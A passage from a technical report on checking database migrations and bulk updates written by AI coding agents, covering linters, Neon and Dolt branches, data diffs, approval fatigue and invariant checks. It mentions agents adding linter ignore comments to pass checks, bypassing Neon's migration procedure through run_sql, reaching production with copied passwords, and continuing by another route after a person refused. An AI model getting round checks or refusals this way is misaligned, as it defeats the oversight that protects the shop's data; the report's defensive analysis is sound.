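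There is advice on checking migrations written by agents, but no measurement of how well it works. *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent, proposes written rules for the agent and a second, cheaper model to review its SQL, but reports no trial of either. Some of the rules also depend on facts that aren't in the SQL file. The reviewing model must check that indexes on tables of more than 100,000 rows use CONCURRENTLY, but its prompt includes only the file. The agent must add an estimated lock time to any migration of a table with more than a million rows. The post acknowledges that the agent can't measure lock time, but the agent will probably supply a number anyway. Squawk's rules are narrower, but they always give the same result for the same file.

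Both linters can be told to ignore a problem. In Squawk, a comment in the migration is enough:

```sql
-- squawk-ignore ban-drop-column
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN paid;
```

The comment `-- squawk-ignore-file`, with no rule named, turns off every Squawk rule for the whole file. A `.squawk.toml` file in the project folder can exclude rules for all migrations. In Strong Migrations, a developer can exempt an operation by wrapping it in a `safety_assured` block. Developers need these exceptions because, for example, dropping an unused column as the final step is correct but still triggers the warning. But an agent that has to get a migration past the linter can add the ignore comment as easily as a force flag, just as it can label a raw statement "additive" in Prisma 8.

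Anyone who reads the migration file can see a `squawk-ignore` comment, unlike a flag typed into a terminal. The release process can run Squawk again with a configuration that the agent can't edit, and send any migration that contains `squawk-ignore` to a person for review. The reviewer needs to know how large the table is and whether anything still reads the column, and Squawk can't provide that information.

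## Rehearsing changes on copy-on-write branches: Neon and Dolt

A team can run a migration on a copy of production to find out how long it will take and whether the existing data will break it. The team can make the copy by dumping the database and restoring it elsewhere, or with PostgreSQL's `CREATE DATABASE ... TEMPLATE`. Both methods normally copy all the data, so an agent that needs five attempts at a migration needs five full copies.

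PostgreSQL 18 can make a cheaper copy:

```sql
SET file_copy_method = 'clone';
CREATE DATABASE shop_rehearsal TEMPLATE shop STRATEGY = FILE_COPY;
```

The server asks the operating system to clone the files. The clone shares the original's disk blocks, and the file system copies a block only when one side changes it. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of databases that support branching, lists the constraints. The file system has to support cloning, as XFS and Btrfs do. The clone has to stay on the same PostgreSQL server, and nobody may be connected to the source database during cloning.

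For the online shop, that last condition means disconnecting the website. The rehearsal would also compete with customers for the server's processor and disk. A team can avoid both problems by restoring last night's backup to a test server once and cloning the restored database for each attempt.

### How Neon, Dolt, Xata and Tiger make a branch

Neon builds branches on the write-ahead log, the record of every change that PostgreSQL also uses for point-in-time recovery. It works like this:

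1. The PostgreSQL server sends each log record to Neon's storage servers. They add new data without overwriting the old, so past versions remain available, as Neon explains.
2. Every record has a position in the log, a number that only increases.
3. To create a branch, Neon notes a position and starts a separate log for the branch. It copies no data. In an example in Neon's code repository, a command creates a branch called `migration_check` at position 0/16F9A00.
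4. Neon starts another PostgreSQL server for the branch.
5. When that server needs a page, the 8-kilobyte unit in which PostgreSQL stores rows, the storage servers take a saved image of the page and apply the later log records to it.

Suppose an agent creates a branch at 14:00, a customer pays for order 7 at 14:05, and the agent cancels order 7 on the branch at 14:10. For the production server, the storage system takes a saved image of the page containing the order and applies all of production's log records, so the order is paid and open. For the branch's server, it starts from the same image but applies production's records only up to 14:00, then the branch's own, so the order is unpaid and cancelled. Neon says that the storage system reads the parent's data for pages that nobody has changed on the branch, and that a copy becomes "a pointer instead of a second set of files".

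This design makes reads slower when a page isn't in the server's memory, because the storage servers may have to apply a chain of log records and then send the page over a network. Neon also has to keep old log records for as long as any branch depends on them, so forgotten branches take up more and more storage.

Dolt stores each table as a tree in its own storage engine. The leaves hold the rows in key order, and each higher node lists the nodes below it. Dolt identifies every node by a hash of its content. A branch is a name that points to one root.

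If the shop's two million orders were stored in such a tree, with 100 orders in each leaf and 100 entries in each higher node (real sizes differ), it would have 20,000 leaves, with levels of 200, two and one node above them. When an agent changes one order, the hashes of its leaf and the three nodes above it change. Dolt writes those four nodes and shares the rest with the other branch. The shop's faulty UPDATE, which cancels all 1,900,000 orders older than 30 days, would rewrite about 19,000 of the 20,000 leaves.

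This structure lets Dolt compare two branches efficiently, because it can skip any part of the tree where the hashes match. Reading takes more work, because Dolt has to follow the tree from the root down to the rows.

Xata and Tiger Data, which both host PostgreSQL, do the copying in a storage system beneath the database, so PostgreSQL reads and writes as though it had an ordinary disk. The storage system divides that disk into blocks and keeps an index of them for each branch. A new branch's index initially points to the parent's blocks, and the storage system copies a shared block for the branch when a write changes it. Ang and colleagues put the block size in such systems at 4 to 64 kilobytes, so changing a single order may copy 64 kilobytes. Each branch also needs its own running PostgreSQL server, which takes longer to start than the index takes to copy.

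### Savepoints compared with branches

PostgreSQL has a lighter tool for trying out changes, the savepoint, which is a named point inside a transaction. `ROLLBACK TO` undoes everything after that point without ending the transaction. Ang and colleagues give an example of a task that savepoints can't fully handle. An agent adds a loyalty tier column to a customers table and fills it in from payment histories. Its test queries show almost all customers in the lowest tier, so it goes back and refills the column using new thresholds.

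The agent can add the column on one branch and make a child branch for each set of thresholds, so a person can look at both. With savepoints, it has to discard the first set of tiers before trying the second. Branches also have names, outlast the session, and allow several programs to connect at once. A transaction belongs to one connection, so the shop's website can't run its tests inside it.

Branches also avoid several problems with previewing changes in a rolled-back transaction. An agent can run `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY` on a branch, and `setval` moves only the branch's counter. Locks on the branch don't delay customers, so a reviewer can take hours. But a transaction opens much faster than any branch, so it is still the better way to preview a single UPDATE that a person can check in seconds.

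### A rehearsal, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to change the shop's `placed_at` column from a time to a date, as in the migration with four faults. It creates a branch of production, connects to the branch's address, and runs a query that the shop depends on before and after the change:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders
WHERE paid = false AND placed_at < now() - interval '30 days';
-- 50000

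ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN placed_at TYPE date;
-- takes about 6 seconds

SELECT count(*) FROM orders
WHERE paid = false AND placed_at < now() - interval '30 days';
-- 50050
```

The timing shows how long customers would be locked out. The second count reveals a problem that no linter would find. PostgreSQL now treats every order as placed at midnight, so if the rehearsal runs at noon, orders from the afternoon of the boundary day already count as past the 30-day mark. That is half of a day's 3,300 orders, and about 3% of them are unpaid, so the shop would cancel about 50 orders too early.

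The team would then run the shop's test suite against the branch, which could reveal that the migration breaks a report that groups orders by hour. After correcting the migration, the agent needs a clean start, which it can get with `reset_from_parent`, a tool in Neon's server for agents that discards a branch's changes and brings it up to date with production. When the migration passes, the release process runs the same file on production, with a lock timeout, and repeats the counts there.

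The branch never becomes production in this procedure, and on Neon it can't, because Neon has no merge. Replaying the SQL works well for schema changes as long as production still has the structure it had when the branch was created. An UPDATE or DELETE selects its rows again when it is replayed, so it may affect orders that nobody saw on the branch.

### Merging a branch instead of replaying the SQL

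Dolt offers a three-way merge, which compares both branches with the state they started from and combines their changes. The merge can go wrong in a way that replaying the SQL avoids, although it sounds safer because production receives the rows that the reviewer approved.

Suppose the agent cancels 50,000 unpaid orders on a branch, and one of those customers pays on production during the review. Dolt merges cell by cell, so it combines the changed `status` from the branch with the changed `paid` from production without reporting a conflict, and the order ends up both paid and cancelled. Rerunning the UPDATE on production would have skipped that order, because it no longer matches the condition `paid = false`. A merge is safer when nobody else writes to the table in the meantime, as with the large analytical tables kept in Apache Iceberg, where teams load new data on an isolated branch, check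 its quality and then publish it.

BranchBench is unclear about which other systems can merge. Its feature table lists merging for Dolt, Tiger and Xata, but its text describes only Dolt as having built-in merge and diff operations. The text is more believable because the table also marks Tiger as unable to compare two branches, and a merge has to work out what each side changed. Storage below the database also tracks which blocks differ, not which orders they contain.

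"Merge" can also mean different things. Supabase's server for agents has tools named `merge_branch` and `rebase_branch`, but the names don't show whether they move rows to production or only schema changes. A team should try a merge on a small test database before letting an agent run one.

### Neon's prepare and complete tools

Neon's MCP server lets an agent manage Neon databases. When Neon first released it, Neon wrote that the migration tools ran the SQL on a side branch and then hinted that the model should test the migration and commit it "as it sees fit". Later versions require the agent to ask the user first, and divide the work between two tools:

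1. The agent calls `prepare_database_migration`. The server creates a temporary branch, runs the SQL there and returns the details.
2. The agent tests the result on the branch with the general tool `run_sql`.
3. It asks the user to approve the migration.
4. It calls `complete_database_migration`. The server runs the SQL on the parent branch, usually production, and deletes the temporary one.

If the SQL fails on the branch, the server retries it once. The tool's description then instructs the agent to stop and not try other tools or workarounds. This rule is sensible, but the agent could ignore it.

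The approval step is weaker. The description requires the agent's message to include the migration's ID, the branch's name and ID, and whether the SQL succeeded, but forbids it from including SQL, data types, default values or constraints. In a sample session published by Neon, the agent reports adding a `created_at` column on a temporary branch, with the result "Success", and the user replies "yeah do it".

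That was enough for the toy table. For the shop's migration, an agent following the same rules would say that it has updated the `placed_at` column, without mentioning the word "date", so the user couldn't tell that two million orders were about to lose their times. A drop and an add would look much like a rename. Neon presumably wrote the rule for people who can't read SQL, but its documentation also tells users to always review and authorise what the model asks to do.

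The same server's `compare_database_schema` tool, which lists the structural differences between a branch and its parent, has better instructions. According to its description, the agent should show the user all the generated SQL before running it, along with the risk of locks and table rewrites. Neon could use the same wording for migrations.

The SQL that runs on production can also differ from the SQL that ran on the branch, because the agent sends it again. In an earlier version, the agent completed a migration by returning its ID. RNWY's *Neon*, a registry's copy of the tool descriptions from April 2026, shows that the agent must now return the "exact SQL" and the branch to apply it to. Neon's *CLAUDE.md*, a guidance file for AI agents that work on the server's code, explains that the server keeps nothing between calls so that Neon can run many copies of it. The model therefore has to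 carry the migration from one step to the next.

A model that copies a long migration may leave out a line or correct something, and these descriptions don't mention a check for such changes. The tool sw-postgres-mcp, which previews writes in a transaction, prevents this by tying each approval to a hash of the statement. Neon could do something similar without storing anything, by signing the SQL in the first step and checking the signature in the last. One advantage of the newer design is that the SQL is now part of the tool call, so an application that asks the user to confirm each call can display it.

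The agent can also skip the procedure, since `run_sql` works on any branch, including production. Another tool, `explain_sql_statement`, uses EXPLAIN with the ANALYZE option, according to its description, and so executes the statement it explains. An agent that used it to preview the shop's UPDATE on production could cancel the orders. A copy of Neon's README on Glama, from early 2026, advised against using the server in production environments, even though one of its tools is meant to apply migrations there.

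### BranchBench

Liu and colleagues observed that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did, but they gave no absolute numbers or time period, so the ratio is little help in estimating the load on any one database. They argue that databases are designed as if rollbacks were rare, while agents may soon fork thousands of nearly identical copies and discard all but one.

Ang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Agentic Data Environments*, tested how near current systems come to that. Each step of their benchmark creates a branch, changes it, queries the result and sometimes deletes the branch. They built five workloads from such steps:

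- **Software development:** five agents change a schema, fill in data and run tests.
- **Failure reproduction:** an agent looks for the transaction that damaged the data. It branches from a healthy state, replays half of the log and checks for the error, then halves the range again. With 1,000 transactions, this takes about ten branches.
- **Data curation:** ten agents try different ways of cleaning faulty records.
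- **Tree search:** agents explore sequences of decisions, such as which warehouse should ship each order, and go deeper where the results look good.
- **Simulation:** 1,000 branches each play out a possible future, and one query summarises them all.

The researchers ran these on Neon, Xata, Tiger and DoltgreSQL, the version of Dolt that accepts PostgreSQL's SQL dialect. They also tested PostgreSQL 18 with file clones and with transactions and savepoints. Each workload had two hours to run.

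| Workload | Steps | Completed on Neon | Completed on Dolt | Other systems that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | All | None |
| Failure reproduction | 10 | All | All | Tiger, file clones, transactions |
| Data curation | 200 | 26 | All | None |
| Tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 | None |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown | File clones, transactions |

No system finished all five workloads. Neon stopped mainly because its service allowed only 20 live branches at a time. Dolt's reads became so slow in the simulation that it didn't shut down properly, and the researchers couldn't count its steps. Tiger hit undocumented request limits. Xata disabled the researchers' access during the experiments, so its failures aren't evidence about its design. Transactions and file clones finished only the two workloads that discard every branch right after checking it.

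Neon and Dolt had opposite strengths. Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Ang and colleagues attribute this mostly to Neon starting a separate server for each branch. Network delay also explains part of the gap, because they ran Dolt on their own machine but reached Neon over a network after failing to run it locally.

According to the paper's summary, Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated, though the range in the detailed results is 2 to 4,000. The slowdown mostly affected queries that read a range of rows. Dolt was faster when a query fetched one row by its key. Adding branches did not by itself slow reads on a single branch.

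Previewing one migration takes one branch, so Neon's limit of 20 and its slower start would hardly matter. Range reads matter more, because counting orders and running a test suite both scan tables. Dolt runs all its branches in one process, and its total read speed stopped rising at four branches, so a heavy rehearsal could slow a production database in the same process. The benchmark doesn't measure this slowdown because it assumes one task has the database to itself.

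The results also show that sharing storage saves little when a migration rewrites the data. In the software development workload, Neon used 4.0 gigabytes of extra storage and Dolt used 93.1 megabytes. Ang and colleagues warn that Neon's storage figures are unreliable, because Neon updates them only hourly and the two systems completed different numbers of steps. Still, it makes sense that Neon used more, because it runs PostgreSQL, which writes new row versions whenever a migration fills in a column. Changing the shop's `placed_at` column to a date would store the whole orders table a second time.

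### What a branch hides

A branch gets no queries from shoppers or reports, so rehearsing a migration there shows none of the lock waits that can take the shop offline. *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations* recommends rehearsing on Neon branches, which has the same limitation. A team could send artificial traffic to the branch, but that traffic would have to include the rare long query that causes the lock waits.

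The migration itself can run slower or faster on a branch than in production. A new branch's server starts with an empty cache, so on Neon it fetches pages from the storage servers and may wait while those servers rebuild them. Production holds much of the same data in memory and may run on a bigger machine. But the branch has no customer queries competing for its processor. Reading the whole table before timing the migration removes part of the error. The result is accurate enough to tell six seconds from an hour, which is usually what the team needs to know.

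The figure is much less useful if the rehearsal runs on a different kind of database from production. PostgreSQL adds a column with a constant default almost instantly because it stores the value once, while Dolt writes the value into every row. Rehearsing this change on Dolt before running it on PostgreSQL would measure writes that PostgreSQL doesn't perform.

Production also keeps changing after the branch is created. Suppose the agent adds a rule that no two customers may share an email address, and the rule holds on a branch created on Monday. If somebody registers an account with an existing customer's address on Tuesday, the migration fails on production on Wednesday, but does no damage.

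Repeating the rehearsal on a fresh branch just before the release keeps the gap between the two short. Some systems can instead move an existing branch forward and keep its changes. In *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026), a preview release of a database that runs inside a web browser, a branch is a timestamp in a shared log, and a REBASE command moves that timestamp to the latest state of the main database.

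Effects outside the database are the most dangerous gap in a branch rehearsal, because the branch contains the data that triggers them. Storing pending refunds in a table makes a rolled-back preview safe, but if the team runs a test copy of the shop's software on a branch, the refund program finds the same pending refunds and sends them to the payment company again. Emails waiting in a table would also go out twice. Before running any software on a branch, the team has to empty these tables and replace the keys for outside services with test keys.

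A database branch covers only the database. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang and colleagues argue that agents need versioning and rollback that cover files, background jobs and services together with the database.

### Personal data on branches

A branch of the shop's database contains the email addresses of all 200,000 customers. Creating one takes a moment and almost no storage, so a team can end up with dozens. Anyone with access to a branch can read those addresses. The company that runs the model can also read any that the agent retrieves, because query results become part of the model's input. Laws on personal data apply to a copy as they do to the original, so if a customer asks the shop to erase her records, it has to erase them from the branches too.

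The usual remedy is masking, which replaces real values with invented ones before anyone uses the copy:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET email = 'customer' || customer_id || '@example.com';
```

This also prevents test software from sending messages to real people. However, the statement rewrites every row in the customers table, so the branch no longer shares that table with production. Doing that for every attempt would be slow on a large database. It is better to mask one branch each night and create the agent's branches from it, although their data can then be up to a day old.

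Masking can also hide the fault that the rehearsal was meant to find. The invented addresses above are all different because each contains the customer's number, so the rule against shared email addresses would pass on the masked branch even if production had 500 duplicates. A team could check such a rule by counting the duplicates in production, using an account that can see only the count. A masking script may also miss names and telephone numbers in free text, such as delivery notes.

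On systems that let users branch from a past state, masking data with an UPDATE leaves the original values in the branch's history. An agent that can create branches could make one from just before the UPDATE and read those values.

### Access to production during a rehearsal

An agent that creates its own branches usually needs access to the cloud provider, which gives it more power than a database password would. Neon's MCP server has a read-only mode, but that mode excludes the tools for creating a branch and preparing a migration. An agent allowed to rehearse a migration therefore also gets the tools that complete migrations, delete branches and delete whole projects. Anthropic's *Neon* listing, through which Claude users add the server, offers the same choice between read-only and full access. PocketOS lost its database through a similarly broad token, which its owner had intended for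 a smaller job.

The release process can instead create the branch and give the agent only the branch's connection string. The team should also set a new database password on the branch. A branch copies PostgreSQL's accounts along with the data, so an agent with the old password might be able to connect to production by changing only the server name in the connection string.

Prisma's planned Migration Runner would handle the whole rehearsal by trying each migration on a duplicate of production. A successful trial would not prove that a migration is safe, because the duplicate would have no customers holding locks and no orders placed after the copy. Madden's July 2026 claim that teams would know "with certainty" whether a migration is safe to deploy is therefore too strong. He described the service as coming soon, and Prisma may not have released it yet.

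## Reviewing bulk changes as row-by-row data diffs

After an agent rehearses an UPDATE on a branch, someone still has to judge whether it changed the right rows. A data diff lists the rows added, removed and changed between two states of a table, usually with the old and new values. It can reveal mistakes that a row count misses. If an agent cancels the ten orders of customer 4171 instead of the ten orders of customer 4117, the count is the same, but the diff shows the wrong customer number beside every order.

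### Joining the old and new tables

If both states are in one database, a single query can compare them. On a disposable branch, the agent can copy the orders table before it runs the corrected UPDATE:

```sql
CREATE TABLE orders_before AS TABLE orders;

UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE paid = false AND placed_at < now() - interval '30 days';

SELECT order_id,
       CASE WHEN b.order_id IS NULL THEN 'added'
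            WHEN a.order_id IS NULL THEN 'removed'
            ELSE 'changed' END AS kind,
       b.status AS old_status,
       a.status AS new_status
FROM orders_before b FULL OUTER JOIN orders a USING (order_id)
WHERE b.* IS DISTINCT FROM a.*;
```

The full outer join pairs each old order with the new one that has the same number and keeps orders that have no match. The last line removes identical pairs. Using `<>` there would also remove every added or deleted order, because comparing a row with a missing one gives null. The open-source tool data-diff also uses an outer join when both tables are in the same database, according to its *Technical explanation*.

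The join needs a stable primary key. If an agent changes 50,000 orders by deleting them and inserting them again under new numbers, the diff lists 50,000 removals and 50,000 additions, and the reviewer can't see what happened to any one order.

Copying the table first also means the diff excludes orders that customers placed after the agent created the branch. Comparing the branch directly with production would include those orders and, on Neon, would require sending a whole table between two servers.

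### Narrowing the search with checksums

When the two tables are on different servers, a tool can compare checksums instead of rows. A checksum is a number computed from all the rows in a range, and in practice it differs if any of them differs. This query splits the shop's two million orders into ten ranges:

```sql
SELECT (order_id - 1) / 200000 AS part,
       count(*),
       sum(('x' || substr(md5(o::text), 18))::bit(60)::bigint)
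FROM orders o
GROUP BY part;
```

It hashes each order, turns part of the hash into a number and adds up the numbers, so the order in which the server reads the rows doesn't matter. The tool runs the query on both servers, finds the range whose results disagree, and splits that range into ten again. If only order 1,234,567 differs, the search goes like this:

| Round | Range that differs | Orders in that range | Orders each server reads |
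|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200,001 to 1,400,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,220,001 to 1,240,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 1,234,001 to 1,236,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 1,234,401 to 1,234,600 | 200 | 2,000 |

The tool then fetches those 200 orders from each server and compares them directly. Each server has read 2,222,000 orders, about 11% more than one pass through the table. Real tools stop splitting sooner, since fetching a few thousand rows takes little work. By default, the tool in SYNQ's documentation stops once a range has fewer than 16,384 rows, which here would be after the third round.

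The method works well for a few isolated differences but badly for most bulk changes. The corrected UPDATE changes 50,000 orders scattered among 1,900,000, or about five in every 200. Nearly every range would differ in every round, so each server would read almost the whole table four times and the tool would still have to fetch almost every row. data-diff's documentation recommends fetching rows earlier when there are many changes. Datafold, which sells a diff tool, used to let customers choose between checksums and reading all the data into one place. According to Carchedi (2025), in *Data Diff gets faster and simpler*, it moved to a single algorithm because the choice required users to understand technical trade-offs.

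Leaving columns out makes the checksums faster but less reliable. data-diff has an option to compare only each row's key and last update time. If an agent's UPDATE changes a row's status but not its update time, the tool reports no difference. A review of an agent's write should therefore compare every column.

### Comparing hashed trees

Dolt, which stores each table as a tree of hashed nodes, doesn't need to compute checksums for the comparison because it already has them. Its diff works as follows:

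1. Compare the hashes of the two root nodes. If they match, the tables are identical.
2. Otherwise, compare the hashes of the nodes below, and skip every pair that matches.
3. Follow the remaining pairs down to the leaves, which hold the rows.
4. Read both leaves in key order. A key found only in the old version is a removal, a key found only in the new version is an addition, and a key with different values is a change.

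This works only if identical rows always produce identical nodes. The layout of an ordinary database tree depends on the order in which rows were inserted. Dolt hashes the keys to decide where each leaf ends, as DoltHub's *Prolly Trees* explains, so the same rows produce the same tree regardless of their edit history.

In *Dolt Diff vs. Sqlite Diff* (2022), DoltHub, the company that makes Dolt, deleted one row from tables of 25,000 to 1,000,000 rows. Dolt took nearly the same time to find the difference at every table size, while SQLite had to scan both copies in full.

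DoltHub describes the work a diff takes as proportional to the size of the change, but Dolt has to read a whole leaf even if only one of its rows has changed. If the shop's leaves hold 100 orders each, the 50,000 cancelled orders would be spread across about 17,700 of the 20,000 leaves, so Dolt would read 88% of the table to list 2.5% of its rows.

### What the reviewer should see

An accurate diff can still be hard to read. DoltHub's *Efficient Diff on Prolly-Trees* (2020) shows one from a table of stock listings, with nine rows changed, four added and one removed. Most of the changes fill in a missing year, but one changes HOOKIPA Pharma's IPO year from 2019, which is correct, to 1995. A reader could easily miss this error among 14 rows, and the shop's diff has 50,000.

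A summary should therefore come before the rows. For the corrected UPDATE, it might look like this:

```text
TOTALS        added   removed   changed
orders            0         0    50,000   (column: status)
customers         0         0         0

GROUPS        old status          new status   paid     orders
              awaiting payment    cancelled    no       49,500
              delivered           cancelled    no          500
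              (any)               cancelled    yes           0

OUTLIERS      most orders for one customer   500  (customer 88120)
              next highest                     5
              newest order changed            30 days old

SAMPLE        order 1204417   awaiting payment -> cancelled
              order  310986   awaiting payment -> cancelled
              order 1795020   delivered        -> cancelled
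```

The totals show that the statement changed one column of one table. The line for paid orders is worth printing even though its count is zero, because the original faulty UPDATE would have made it 1,850,000.

The groups also show a fault in the manager's request. The shop has already delivered 500 of these orders, and the outliers show that all 500 belong to one customer, perhaps a hotel that pays by invoice every three months. The agent has followed its instruction exactly, but the change would cancel orders that the shop's best customer intends to pay for.

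The software should choose the groups itself, for example by using every column that has only a few different values.

### How many rows to read

Reading a random sample of the rows is a natural shortcut. If a share *p* of the changed rows is wrong, a sample of *n* rows misses every error with a probability of about

```text
(1 - p)^n
```

The 500 delivered orders are 1% of the changes, so a random sample of 50 rows has about a 60% chance of containing none of them (0.99^50).

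| Rows read | Misses every error if 1% are wrong | Misses every error if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 95% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Almost never | 5% |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a reviewer needs to check about three divided by the share of wrong rows, or 300 rows if 1% are wrong. The table size hardly matters, so 300 rows would be as informative about 1,900,000 changes as about 50,000. The 95% figure assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong row. A tired reviewer who recognises only half of them would have a 22% chance of finding no errors when checking 300 rows.

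The grouped summary always shows the delivered orders, and the reviewer has two lines to read. Sampling a few rows from each group also guarantees that the reviewer sees examples from rare groups.

For numbers, sorting by the size of the change works well. Suppose an agent raises 20,000 prices by 5% but accidentally multiplies two of them by 105 instead of 1.05. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including at least one of those two. Sorting by the ratio of new price to old puts both at the top of the list. Sorting is much less useful if the agent has applied the 5% increase to 200 prices that should have stayed the same, because those look like all the others.

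Some diff tools also save computing time by comparing only a sample of rows. In an example from Datafold's *In database diffing*, a tolerance of 5% and a confidence of 95% require a sample of about 200 rows. That may be enough to estimate how similar two large tables are. But if an agent wrongly changed 500 of the shop's two million orders, a random sample of 200 would include none of them 95% of the time. Datafold's *Best Practices* acknowledges that sampling is less suitable for auditing every changed value, which it calls rare in practice. Approving an agent's write to production requires such an audit, so the tool should compare every row and sample only when choosing what to show the reviewer.

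### Systems that put agents' changes through review

DoltHub markets row-by-row diff review as a way to let agents write to a database. In its *Dolt, The Database for AI Agents Video* (2026), every agent works on its own branch, and live data changes only when a person approves the merge. *Safe Agent Writes in Workbench Demo* (2025), also from DoltHub, claims that the company's interface displays diffs instantly on tables of 26 million rows. Even if it does, a person would still need a summary to understand a large diff.

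DoltHub's *Agentic Systems Need Version Control* (2025) argues that pressing "Approve" moves the blame from the agent to the person, and that this improves quality. The blame gives the person a reason to look carefully, but it does little to prevent errors if the change is too large to check.

Bauplan applies the same idea to a lakehouse, a collection of large tables for analysis stored as files in the cloud. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each write creates a commit that records the current version of every table. Agents write on branches, and a merge publishes all the changed tables at once without moving any files. If an agent drops a table, the user can restore it from an earlier commit.

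Human review is optional in this design. The paper's sample program merges a branch without human involvement if the agent's job succeeded and `verification_passed()` returns true. The paper calls the merge inspectable but doesn't describe a row-by-row diff for reviewers. An earlier Bauplan paper, *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026), has people check contracts and outcomes.

Using a formal model of GitLake, Sheng and colleagues also found a way for bad data to reach production. If a job that updates several tables fails halfway, GitLake leaves its unfinished branch open for debugging. Another agent can start from that branch and later merge its work into production, leaving a new version of one table beside old versions of the tables computed from it. Each table is valid by itself, so a reviewer checking the diff table by table might well approve it. The researchers have not settled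 on a fix.

Bauplan's customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week, and Sheng and colleagues expect human checking to become the bottleneck. They have experimented with letting people query unmerged branches, which gives quicker but less certain answers. That works for analysis, but not for an action like cancelling an order, which the shop must either do or not do.

### How carefully people approve

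Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to a whole proposal than to single commands. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

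Anthropic's experiment is more direct evidence. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

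The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding a live database may do better. Anthropic also used the result to promote auto mode, which replaces the person with a classifier (a model that allows or blocks each command). The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment tested single commands, and the results might differ for people reading a long data diff. Still, the decline over a session is a reason to ask for approval rarely.

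Auto mode also did better in a second comparison, of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

The classifier isn't a substitute for reviewing a bulk change. In an earlier test, it allowed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. As Anthropic first described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output, so it might detect that the shop's faulty UPDATE lacks the payment condition, but not that the statement matched 1,900,000 orders. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production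 themselves.

Approval prompts are partly at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects (some reports belong to both groups). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that agents show diffs for file edits, but most approval prompts for commands contain only the raw command on one line. An agent's UPDATE usually appears as a raw command, although it may change far more than a file edit does.

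An agent may also continue after a reviewer refuses a command. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. The study recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible. A data diff makes that easier, because the shop could restore the 50,000 old statuses from the diff's saved list.

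For the shop, approving one summarised diff at the end of the task should work better than approving fifty individual statements. The tool must then commit only what the person approved.

### Rules that a program can check

A program doesn't tire after 50 prompts, so it should check whatever someone can express as a rule. An invariant is a condition that must hold after a change, or must be the same before and after. This query tests the rule that a bulk cancellation must not touch paid orders:

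```sql
-- must return 0
SELECT count(*)
FROM orders_before b JOIN orders a USING (order_id)
WHERE a.paid AND a.status = 'cancelled'
  AND b.status IS DISTINCT FROM 'cancelled';
```

It returns 0 for the corrected UPDATE and about 1,850,000 for the faulty one, which the tool can roll back without asking anybody. The rule compares two states because some paid orders may already have been cancelled for good reasons, such as a refund. A permanent constraint against paid, cancelled orders would block those refunds.

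The classic invariant in accounting is that totals must balance. When Alice pays Bob $100, the sum of all accounts should stay the same. Checking that sum catches a payment that stops halfway, but not one that credits Carol instead of Bob, because the total is still right.

Databases can enforce some rules while a statement runs. Ang and colleagues, in *Agentic Data Environments*, describe an agent that copies credit card receipts into a table of business expenses, where tax law allows a deduction of at most half the cost of a meal:

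```text
SOURCE Receipts SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Expenses.biz_use <= 0.5 OR Receipts.category != 'Meal'
```

An ordinary CHECK constraint on the expenses table could not express this, because the category is in the receipts table. Their system rewrites the agent's query so that the database tests the rule against the receipt behind each new row. A similar rule can stop an agent from inventing expenses by requiring each one to come from a real receipt. The checks added almost no time to a standard set of analytical queries on five database systems, but those queries mainly read data, so large writes could slow down more. The checks give deterministic results, whereas language models did poorly when the same researchers asked them to check a simple rule.

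Someone has to think of each rule in advance. Nobody at the shop would have written one about invoice customers before the summary revealed them. An agent that left payment out of the UPDATE may leave it out of the rules for the same reason. Like a linter's settings, the rules belong somewhere the agent can't edit them. In GitLake's sample program, `verification_passed()` is only as strict as its author makes it, and Bauplan expects agents to write such programs.

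Violations in old data can also cause false alarms. If 300 orders already violated a rule before the change, a check that requires zero violations will fail however careful the agent was, and staff will soon learn to ignore it. Comparing the number of violations before and after avoids this, but it misses new violations if the change repairs the same number of old ones. The check should therefore compare the lists of offending orders before and after the change.

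Mixing up customers 4117 and 4171 would not break any rule about totals, payments or keys. A rule could catch the error only by requiring all the changed orders to belong to customer 4117, with that number taken directly from the manager's request.

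## Errors in write SQL generated by language models, and which previews catch them

Most tests of how well language models generate SQL contain no write operations. WikiSQL, Spider and BIRD, three large sets of plain-language questions for models to translate into SQL, contain only SELECT queries, according to *Live API-Bench* (2025). *AgentBench* (2023), an early exception, reports the same gap in existing datasets and adds its own INSERT and UPDATE tasks.

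### Benchmarks that include writes

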